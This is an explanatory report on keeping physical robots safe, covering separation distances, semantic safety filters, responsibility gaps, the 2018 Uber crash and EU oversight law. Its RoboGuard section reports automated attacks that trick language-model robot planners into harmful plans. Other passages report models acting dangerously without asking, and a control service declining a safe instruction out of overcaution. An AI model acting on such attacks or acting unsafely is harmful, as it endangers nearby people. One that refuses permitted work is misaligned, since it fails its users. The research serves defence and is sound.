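Here *v<sub>h</sub>* and *v<sub>r</sub>* are the speeds of the person and the robot, *T* is the reaction time and *a* is the braking deceleration. *C* is an allowance for sensor errors and for a hand that reaches in before the sensor detects it. The term with *v<sub>h</sub>* is the distance the person walks while the robot reacts and brakes.

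*Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (2026) works out the required distance for one robot under two sets of conditions:

| | Better conditions | Worse conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Person's speed | 1.6 m/s | 1.6 m/s |
| Robot's speed | 1.0 m/s | 1.0 m/s |
| Reaction time | 0.20 s | 0.26 s |
| Braking | 2.0 m/s² | 1.2 m/s² |
| Allowance | 0.33 m | 0.43 m |
| Required distance | 1.90 m | 2.86 m |

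Weaker braking accounts for 0.70 of the extra 0.96 metres. If a robot's brakes wear out and nobody measures them again, its software may treat a distance of 2 metres as safe when that is 0.6 metres too close.

*Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (2026) describes how a factory robot can slow down, stop and resume full speed without a supervisor having to decide anything. A laser scanner monitors a protective field around the robot and a larger warning field around that. As someone walks through the warning field, the robot's top speed falls in proportion to the remaining distance. If the person enters the protective field, the robot stops. It returns to full speed once both fields are clear.

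This suits factories because employers control who comes in. According to ISO, the standard excludes medical, healthcare and military uses, as well as places open to the public. Distance rules also don't work for a robot that washes or lifts people. Such robots need the other method in the 2016 specification, which allows contact but limits how hard it can be. *Reactive and Safety-Aware Path Replanning for Collaborative Applications* (2025) explains that, under this method, the robot's top speed depends on its effective mass and the part of a person's body it might touch.

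### Limits on place and time

A machine that travels also needs limits on where it may go and for how long. A geofence is a software boundary that keeps a drone or a delivery robot inside a permitted area or out of a forbidden one.

The boundary has to allow for stopping distance. A drone flying at 15 m/s that reacts in one second and brakes at 5 m/s² needs 37.5 metres to stop, so its software has to trigger the stop at least that far inside the real boundary. The software also needs an accurate position reading. Feng and colleagues point out that fake GPS signals can corrupt this reading, so a drone could fly out of its area while its software calculated that it was still inside.

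A robot needs only a clock to enforce a time limit. If a drone's permission to fly expires after 20 minutes unless somebody renews it, the mission ends even if a jammer has cut the radio link. At 15 m/s, the drone can travel no more than 18 kilometres in that time. But it still needs a safe place to land when the time is up, which may be hard to find over a lake or a motorway.

### Harms that distance cannot express

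A household robot can obey every limit described so far and still cause harm. It could move slowly, keep half a metre from a toddler and never leave the kitchen, but put a hot pan on a low table beside the child, who touches it a minute later.

To prevent this, a program has to recognise that the pan is hot, that the child can reach it and that toddlers grab things. Simple measurements rarely capture all that. *SafeVLA-Bench* (2026), which checks robots' recorded movements against fixed limits, does not score heat damage or real spills, because doing so would require extra sensor signals and validated rules. Developers have therefore turned to large AI models to judge whether an action makes sense, but these models lack much of the simplicity that made the other filters easy to check.

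One approach is to give the model a "robot constitution", a set of rules in ordinary language. An early version from Google told a model not to choose tasks that involved people, animals, sharp objects or electrical appliances, according to OODA Loop. Rules this broad would prevent accidents, but they would also exclude most kitchen tasks. Google's robots also stopped automatically if the force on their joints became too high.

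Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025), in *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, automatically generated more specific rules from images of real scenes and hospital reports of injuries. They tested the rules on a benchmark called ASIMOV, with 500,000 situations and 3 million instructions. With the best generated constitution, the model's judgment matched people's in 84.3% of cases, a better result than with human-written constitutions or none. Anyone can read and change a constitution, but nothing forces the model to follow it.

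Google DeepMind's second version of the benchmark is smaller and harder. Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?*, used American emergency-room reports and industrial safety rules to generate texts, images and short videos, which people then labelled:

| Material | Question for the model | Result in September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 319 texts | Which injury is most likely? | 92.3% correct on average for three leading models |
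| The same texts | How does a given action change the danger? | 74% correct at best |
| 287 videos | When is the last moment to intervene? | Gemini 2.5 Pro was wrong by 0.75 seconds on average |
| 164 images | Which objects can this robot handle within its limits? | Models broke the limits in 38.6% to 75% of cases |

The models could identify a danger in a written description, but they were less reliable with pictures and with the limits of a particular machine, which matter most for a robot. A delay of 0.75 seconds is also long when a gripper can reach someone's fingers in 0.3 seconds. After extra training on just 200 examples, a Google model had the lowest violation rate of any tested. No robot moved in these tests, so they measured the models' judgment rather than how a robot would behave.

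In July 2026, Google DeepMind added ASIMOV-Agentic, a test of whether a planner refuses unsafe actions and asks for help. Hansen and Xu (2026), in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*, also report that the company's planner halted a humanoid when someone came near and restarted it only when the area was clear. In a separate test of identifying when an event happens, the planner's average error was 0.96 seconds, during which a robot walking at 1.5 m/s covers about 1.4 metres. In the model card, *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), Google DeepMind forbids safety-critical uses, such as healthcare and transport.

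*ARC* (2026), a proposal for certifying robots, objects that ASIMOV-Agentic tests a model's behaviour but does not certify a whole system or establish what a particular robot may do at a particular site. The objection is fair, because a planner with an excellent score might still control an arm with worn brakes, or be used in a nursery after its developers tested it in an office.

### Turning rules into a checkable plan

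RoboGuard combines a language model's judgment with a program that engineers can check. Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues designed it for robots that plan with a language model, which a malicious user might trick (*Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots*, 2025).

A second language model receives general rules, such as "do not physically harm anyone", and a map of the robot's surroundings. It never receives the user's request, so the user cannot trick it directly. It turns the rules into exact conditions for that place, such as "never go to person 1" or "if you go to the doorway, leave it again". An ordinary program checks the robot's plan against these conditions. If the plan breaks one, the program replaces it with a plan that satisfies them all.

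The researchers tested seven kinds of harmful request, including blocking an emergency exit and hitting a person, each in ten wordings and three types of surroundings. An automated attack made the unprotected planner produce an unsafe plan 92.3% of the time. With RoboGuard, this fell to 2.3%, or 5.2% when the attacker could see the guardrail's inner workings. In tests with a real wheeled robot, RoboGuard stopped all the attacks.

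The checking program is provably correct, but only for the conditions it receives. Without step-by-step reasoning, the second model wrote worse conditions, and successful attacks rose from 4.3% to 12.8%. RoboGuard also needs an accurate map. In one trial, it had no condition about people until the robot detected somebody and added them to the map. It could protect the toddler only if the map showed the child and marked the pan as hot. RoboGuard doesn't cover vision-language-action models, because they produce movements directly, with no list of steps to check.

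### How well this works in late 2026

General-purpose AI models can now control robot arms directly, but they often miss dangers in the scene. In *When Coding Agents Get Arms*, Sun and Zhang (2026) gave such models harmless-sounding requests that the surroundings made dangerous, such as wiping a power strip when the only cloth was wet. Between 71% and 100% of runs ended in an unsafe outcome, depending on the model and its settings. No model refused or asked before acting. Sun and Zhang built a danger into every task, so these figures don't show how often ordinary chores would end unsafely.

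In *LEASH*, Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested a wider range of tasks, 92 in simulation and 13 on a physical arm. They counted near misses as harmful, such as carrying a knife over someone's hand. They also added a filter, itself called LEASH, in which a fast AI model uses camera images to rate the safety of the task and of each proposed action. The filter checks again just before the gripper opens or pours. This check could catch the hot pan, because the danger begins when the robot lets go.

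| Model controlling the arm | Setting | Harmful runs: without → with filter | Safe successes: without → with filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | Simulation | 11.2% → 0% | 79.0% → 80.8% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | Simulation | 18.5% → 1.4% | 72.1% → 78.6% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Simulation | 9.1% → 5.8% | 75.0% → 79.7% |
| GPT-6 Luna | Simulation | 61.2% → 12.7% | 23.2% → 51.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Physical arm | 3 → 0 of 13 | 7 → 11 of 13 |
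| Grok 4.7 | Physical arm | 10 → 5 of 13 | 3 → 7 of 13 |

These are large improvements, but there are few physical tests. A robot that causes harm in 21% of runs has about a 5% chance of completing 13 runs without causing any.

Part of the remaining harm with GPT-6 Luna and Grok 4.7 came from unsteady movement. Grok 4.7 hit the table and a camera. A household robot will probably need both a filter that judges the meaning of an action and limits on distance and force, because the filter is poorly suited to catching unsteady movement and the limits don't protect against a hot pan.

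### Proof, simulation and field tests

A mathematical proof covers every case that meets its assumptions, including cases nobody thought to test. If an assumption turns out to be false, as happened with the sensor error of 0.6 metres, the guarantee no longer holds.

Simulation can cover many dangerous situations without putting anyone at risk. Zhu and colleagues ran 3,312 trials in simulation and 143 on a physical arm. But simulated results can also be misleading. In simulated scenes with people, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol rarely declined a task, but on the physical arm they never completed either of two tasks that involved a blade and a person's hand.

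Tests in homes and on roads include what a simulation leaves out. But showing that failures are rare can take tens of thousands of runs, and a large software update may require repeating them.

The three kinds of evidence are most useful together. If engineers have proved that a filter works whenever the sensor's error is below 0.2 metres and the brakes deliver 2 m/s², they can concentrate their field tests on the sensor and the brakes, which is much easier than waiting for accidents. A technician can measure the brakes every morning, and a day's walk through a hospital can produce thousands of distance readings, although readings taken moments apart often share the same error. *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* treats reaction time, braking and sensor error as quantities to keep measuring while the robot is in use.

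This works less well for filters that judge meaning. A laser can't measure whether something is dangerous to a toddler, so developers have to rely mostly on many varied tests.

### Do safety filters make robots too cautious?

A low rate of harm proves little by itself, because a robot that never moves will never hurt anyone. Zhu and colleagues also tested a commercial robot-control service, the Dream API, which caused no harm in 39 simulated runs but safely completed only 28.2% of them. In one task, after the user mentioned a peanut allergy, the robot didn't carry out a safe instruction to put down a plate.

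In tests, the filters interfered little with the robots' work. LEASH made the average run 1.66% longer, 249 seconds instead of 245, for the two models whose times the researchers compared. Safe successes rose for every model with LEASH, partly because the model could try a safer approach after an action was blocked. With RoboGuard, the robot completed all the safe tasks in the test. *ShieldVLA* (2026) aims to limit interference during training as well. It trains the robot only to do its task well while the situation is safe, and adds training in recovery only when the robot gets close to an unsafe situation.

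The objection is much stronger when people are nearby. With the filter, four of the models that Zhu and colleagues tested on the physical arm safely completed 11 of the 13 tasks. All four failed the other two, which were moving a cleaver around a hand and handing someone a small knife. They also failed these without the filter, so the filter can't be the only cause. Refusing to hand over a knife may be sensible, but a care robot that was equally cautious around people would be of little use.

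The main drawback of distance limits is the space they take up. If a robot has to stop whenever someone comes within 2.86 metres instead of 1.90, the area people must stay out of grows from about 11 to 26 square metres. In a small workshop, staff might keep setting off the stop by accident and be tempted to switch the scanner off. A slightly looser limit that people leave on may then protect them better than a strict one. Managers can check for this problem by recording how often the filter stops the robot and why. They can then move the workbench or slow the robot down before anyone bypasses the scanner.

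## Who is responsible when no person could have intervened?

A runtime safety filter can work exactly as its programmers intended and still let a robot break a visitor's wrist, for example because a sensor overestimates how far away the visitor is. The programmers never saw that sensor, the technician found it accurate when checking it last month, and the supervisor noticed the problem only when the visitor cried out. It is hard to say which of them, if any, deserves the blame.

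### The responsibility gap

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argued that learning machines would make such cases common, and that sometimes there would be nobody to blame. The argument has five steps:

1. It is fair to blame people for an event only if they knew the relevant facts and could have acted differently.
2. With an ordinary machine, somebody usually meets this condition. If the machine works as its manual describes, the operator can predict and control it. If it doesn't, the manufacturer is responsible.
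3. A machine that learns during use changes its own behaviour, so its manufacturer can no longer predict what it will do in a particular situation.
4. The operator often can't supervise it either, because it is too fast or has information that the operator lacks.
5. When such a machine causes harm, there may therefore be nobody whom it is fair to blame.

In one of the paper's examples, a robotic pet dog learns that galloping saves battery power, then runs into a small child. The maker never programmed it to gallop, and the parents only switched the toy on.

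The third step is weaker for many of today's robots than for that dog. A vision-language-action model usually stops learning before it is sold and changes only when its developer sends an update, so the developer can at least test the version on sale. But the developer can't work out the model's behaviour from its parameters, and tests tend to miss rare failures. The fourth step has held up better, since nobody can approve 50 movements a second.

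Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, reached a similar conclusion about war. The paper imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have already surrendered, and considers whom a court could try for the crime:

- **The programmers** may have warned the army that the weapon could attack the wrong targets. The more it learns from experience, the less its choices reflect their work. Sparrow compares blaming them to blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.
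- **The commander** took a risk, much like an officer who orders artillery fire knowing that some shells will land off target. But a shell doesn't select its target, and the more freely a weapon does so, the less fair it is to punish the person who launched it.
- **The machine** is a poor candidate because punishment only makes sense for something that can suffer.

Sparrow holds that a just war requires someone to be answerable for each death, and concludes that using autonomous weapons would be unethical. Matthias thinks society cannot do without learning machines and will have to change its moral and legal rules instead.

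Sparrow's argument is about weapons with far more independence than a drone that recognises tanks. Sparrow accepts that the autonomous weapons of the time were comparable to other long-range weapons that can go astray. For weapons like these, the comparison with artillery seems right, and the commander is responsible.

### Replies to the argument

The most natural reply is that whoever decided to use the machine is responsible. A drunk driver may be unable to control the car at the moment of a crash, but is still to blame for drinking before driving. A manager who puts a robot on a care home's night shift, knowing that it often fails to detect people on the floor, has made a similar choice. The manager had weeks to decide, so it doesn't matter that nobody could have reacted within half a second.

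The manager can also be to blame without knowing which resident the robot will fail. People are often to blame for taking a risk without knowing who will suffer from it, as when someone drives too fast past a school. Matthias correctly objected that statistics about a machine's reliability don't rule out a particular error, but that doesn't remove the blame for taking the risk.

This reply works less well if the manager relied on the supplier's test results and could not check them. The supplier is to blame if it hid failures. But if it tested carefully and the harm came from a situation nobody had thought of, there may be nobody to blame. That also happens with ordinary machines. Matthias gives the example of a technician who loses a remote-controlled Mars vehicle in a sandstorm, where society blames nobody and shares the cost. Such a gap is tolerable if it is rare, but it becomes a serious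 problem if companies can profit from it by testing less.

In *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, Champagne and Tonkens propose "blank check" responsibility, in which a person of high standing accepts responsibility for a machine's actions in advance. This removes some of the unfairness, because the person volunteered. But signing such a promise gives a general no more power over the weapon. The promise is most useful if the general can also refuse to deploy the weapon.

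Others would share the responsibility among everyone who contributed. This fits the way engineers build robots, but it can leave each person with a share too small to matter. In the 1980s, a software error in the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, led to at least six massive overdoses. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) cites an earlier analysis in which so many people were involved, from programmers to executives, that the responsibility of the key individuals was obscured. Sharing responsibility therefore works best if the company has recorded who made each decision before anything goes wrong.

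Under liability without fault, the manufacturer pays for the harm a defective product causes, even if nobody was careless. Injured people can therefore be compensated without proving that an engineer made a mistake. If 10,000 household robots cause five injuries a year, at an average cost of €200,000 each, compensation costs €100 per robot per year. The manufacturer can insure against this cost and add it to the price.

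This seems the best answer to the practical problem, but it leaves part of the moral problem unsolved. A family may want an explanation or an admission of wrongdoing as well as a payment, and a company may keep paying for injuries instead of preventing them if that is cheaper.

### Two tests for meaningful human control

*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) proposes preventing the responsibility gap through design. It sets out two conditions a machine must meet for people to have meaningful control over it.

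The "tracking" condition requires the machine's behaviour to respond to the relevant human reasons and the facts that matter for them, so that it would act differently if those reasons or facts were different. For example, an image classifier seemed to distinguish wolves from huskies but was detecting snow in the background. It gave the right answers for the wrong reason, and would have misclassified a husky in the snow as a wolf.

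The "tracing" condition requires at least one person involved in designing or using the machine to understand both what it can do and that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects. Nobody meets this condition if the programmers know a weapon's limits but consider the army responsible for its use, while the commander accepts responsibility but overestimates the weapon.

Neither condition requires a person to act at the last moment. A machine that moves too fast for anyone to stop can therefore still be under meaningful human control if it responds to the right reasons and somebody understood it well enough beforehand. Meeting the conditions also does not make a machine good. If a commander knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack, the weapon is under meaningful human control and the commander is guilty.

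The table applies both tests to a robot in the room of the woman with dementia who gets out of bed at night, and to the Cruise taxi that dragged a pedestrian in 2023.

| | Care robot | Driverless taxi |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant reasons | Prevent a fall; respect her refusal of touch and the wishes she expressed earlier | Leave the traffic lane after a crash, unless moving could hurt someone |
| Tracking | Passes if it backs away when she refuses help and calls the nurse only when she is at risk. Fails if it responds in the same way whether or not she is steady on her feet. | Failed, because the car pulled over as if nobody were underneath it |
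| Tracing | Passes if a manager knows how often it misjudges her balance and accepts responsibility for its settings. Fails if only the manufacturer knows its error rate and only the nurse feels responsible. | Passes if someone who approved the pull-over rule understood what a misclassified collision could lead to, and accepted responsibility for it. A name on a form is not enough. |

Different machines also need different standards. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven suggest that a healthcare robot should be more responsive to signs of distress than a robot in a shop. A car should follow all traffic rules and some unwritten customs, but not every driver's personal interpretation of them. They add that changing a machine's surroundings can help it meet the standard. A car that can't deal safely with cyclists might still be under meaningful control in a lane that cyclists can't enter.

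A common objection is that it is hard to measure whether a system passes the tests. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven require a "reasonable threshold" of reliability but don't set one, because it depends on the system's purpose. Tracking also concerns what a machine would do in situations that may never occur. If 20 yes-or-no facts matter to a care robot's decision, they can combine in more than a million ways, and nobody will test them all.

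In *Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness*, Mecacci and Santoni de Sio began to turn the tracking condition into design requirements for cars that people and software take turns driving. A care home could roughly measure tracing by asking the night nurse what the robot would do in ten situations and comparing the answers with what it actually does. A nurse who gets only four right doesn't understand the robot well enough. But no measurement can settle whose reasons should count, for example when a resident wants to be alone and her daughter wants the robot to watch her.

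### The moral crumple zone

When there is a gap in responsibility, people may blame whoever was closest. Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Blaming an operator who had limited control over the technology protects the technology's reputation.

One of Elish's main cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. The operators made the accident worse by shutting off pumps that were cooling the reactor, and early headlines blamed human error. But the control room had no direct indicator of the cooling-water level in a crucial tank. The operators had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full, so they misjudged the level. Managers had also known for weeks about trouble with the pipe that became blocked and started the accident.

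Elish thinks moral crumple zones are most likely to form just after a highly publicised accident, before anyone has investigated it properly. In the Therac-25 case, by contrast, the technicians largely escaped blame. The public learned of the overdoses about two years after the first one, when investigators had already traced them to the software. The people blamed may not be operators. If a driverless car brakes in ways that human drivers don't expect, the driver who hits it from behind may take all the blame for what was partly a misunderstanding.

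### The Uber crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg, aged 49, as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself, with an operator, Rafaela Vasquez, in the driver's seat. The National Transportation Safety Board, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the last seconds in NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019):

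| Time before impact | Software | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6 s | Had not yet detected Herzberg | Began to look down |
| 5.6 s | Detected her but classified her as a vehicle | Looking down |
| 5.2 to 1.5 s | Switched between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other" | Looking down |
| 1.2 s | Recognised an emergency and suppressed braking for one second, without an alert | Looked up about 1 s before impact |
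| 0.2 s | Sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 s | Switched off when the operator took over | Turned the wheel |

The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph. Its software never classified her as a pedestrian, because its design did not allow for people crossing outside a crosswalk. Each time the software reclassified her, it discarded her earlier positions, which it needed to predict her path. Uber had added the one-second delay because it worried that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres. It had also switched off Volvo's built-in emergency braking.

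An operator who relied on the alert would have had only 0.2 seconds to act, which is too short to respond, but one who was watching the road would have had much longer. The car was nearly 110 metres away when its sensors first detected Herzberg. It would have needed about 76 metres to stop, assuming the average takeover time of 2.72 seconds and hard braking. Vasquez might not have been able to see Herzberg as early as the sensors detected her, but the NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

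Vasquez had spent 34% of the driving time looking down towards the bottom of the centre console. Authorities said she was streaming a television show on her phone. Her lawyers said the show was on a phone on the passenger seat and that she was checking a work messaging program on another phone, according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023).

The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor assessment of risks, weak oversight of operators and failure to guard against their loss of attention as contributing factors. It also listed Herzberg's decision to cross there and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing. The board's chairman called the crash "the last link of a long chain" of actions and decisions by an organisation that did not put safety first, according to Insurance Journal's *U.S.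 Safety Agency Faults Uber, Driver in Probe of 2018 Autonomous Car* (2019).

The criminal case concerned only Vasquez, the safety driver. Prosecutors declined to charge Uber, which quickly settled with Herzberg's family. In September 2020 prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide, according to the Arizona State Law Journal's *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*. On 28 July 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

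Elish used the crash as an example of a moral crumple zone before prosecutors had charged anyone. The description is only partly right. Vasquez had one task, enough time to do it and a working brake pedal, so some of the blame is fair. But Uber gave a single person a job that research had long shown people do badly, then removed the automatic braking that might have compensated. A fair outcome would probably have penalized the company too.

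### What European law requires

The best-known legal duty of human oversight is in Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, which requires makers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, avoid trusting it too much, override it, and interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a safe state. The organisation using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

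Few robot makers have to comply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amendment adopted in July 2026, postponed the duties and changed which law covers robots:

| Law | Effect on robots | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Product Liability Directive | Makers pay for harm from defective products, including software | Products put on the market after 9 December 2026 |
| Machinery Regulation | General safety rules for most robots | Due to apply from 20 January 2027 |
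| AI Act, for listed uses such as recruitment and critical infrastructure | Human oversight and other high-risk duties | 2 December 2027 |
| AI Act, for products such as medical devices, toys and lifts | The same duties | 2 August 2028 |
| AI duties for machinery | Similar duties, through the Machinery Regulation | After the European Commission adopts further rules |

Most factory and household robots count as machinery, and the AI Act's high-risk rules no longer apply directly to AI in machinery, according to Mondaq's *The Digital Omnibus On AI Enters Into Force Today* (2026). The Commission must instead add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation, according to *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*, a guide to the amendment. Driverless cars were already in a similar position because they have their own approval rules.

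A care robot that qualifies as a medical device stays under the AI Act. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), systems on the market before the August 2028 deadline are exempt unless their design changes significantly, although a separate rule covers systems for public authorities. A company that launches a robot in 2027 could therefore keep selling the same model to private clinics after the deadline without meeting the oversight duty.

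EUROGIP, a French organisation that works on occupational risks, says manufacturers may rely on technical standards written for the AI Act until the machinery rules are ready. Most of those standards don't exist yet. By October 2026 the standards bodies had published one, on quality management, as the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) records in a later update.

The Machinery Regulation already requires a machine whose behaviour evolves to stay within its defined task and space. An autonomous mobile machine must, where relevant, have a supervisory function that lets a person receive information from the machine and stop it remotely. The regulation does not require an emergency stop on a machine where one would not reduce the risk.

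The Product Liability Directive comes closest to answering Matthias. An injured person has to show that the robot was defective and caused the harm, but not that anyone was careless. Courts must consider a product's ability to keep learning after sale when they judge whether it is defective. They can also presume a defect when one is likely but the technology makes it excessively difficult to prove. The maker remains liable for defects that come from its own updates. It can usually escape liability, however, by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, so part of the responsibility gap may remain for unforeseeable failures. The Commission proposed a separate directive on AI liability but withdrew it in 2025.

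### The United States and China

The United States has no general equivalent of the AI Act's oversight duty for civilian robots. Federal regulators can demand crash reports and recalls for cars, states decide who may test or operate them, and injured people sue under state law. The NTSB found in 2019 that federal guidance gave no way to evaluate an automated driving system, and that some states had written their own requirements as a result. States can respond quickly under this arrangement, as California did when it suspended Cruise's permits, but pedestrians' protection varies from state to state.

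California has also closed one small gap in responsibility. A police officer who stops a driverless car has no driver to ticket, so since July 2026 officers have been able to send the company a notice of the violation.

China has begun to register humanoid robots. Several of the humanoids that hit spectators in 2026 were performing at public shows, where the manufacturer, the owner, the rental company and the person with the remote control may all be different parties. A register can help investigators identify the machine and some of them, but it doesn't determine which of them should have put up a barrier.

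### Can human oversight work when there is no time to react?

A legal duty of human oversight can still be met when no person could react in time, but putting someone beside a stop button does not meet it. If a child steps out two metres in front of a robot moving down a corridor at 1.5 m/s, a supervisor who takes three seconds to react will be more than a second too late. More training or a clearer screen will not make the supervisor fast enough.

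Article 14 allows a better approach because it requires oversight suited to the machine's risks, autonomy and setting. A person can set the corridor robot's speed limit, choose the hours when it runs, review its near misses each week and take it out of service, while an automatic brake has to stop it before it hits the child. This is real oversight if the person has the test results, can change the limits and has the authority to refuse a manager who wants the robot to go faster; otherwise, the company has only assigned someone the blame.

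Regulators could check claims about real-time supervision with a drill. An inspector would trigger 50 harmless faults during ordinary shifts and count how many the supervisor stops in time. If the supervisor stops only ten, the company shouldn't be allowed to list the supervisor as its protection against that kind of fault, and a court should hesitate to blame the supervisor for missing the next one.

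Britain has gone furthest in writing this principle into law. Under its Automated Vehicles Act 2024, which is not yet fully in force, the person in the driver's seat is generally immune from prosecution for the way an authorised car drives itself, and a company is responsible for how the car drives. The person must take over when the car signals them to, but only after a warning period that gives them enough time to do so.
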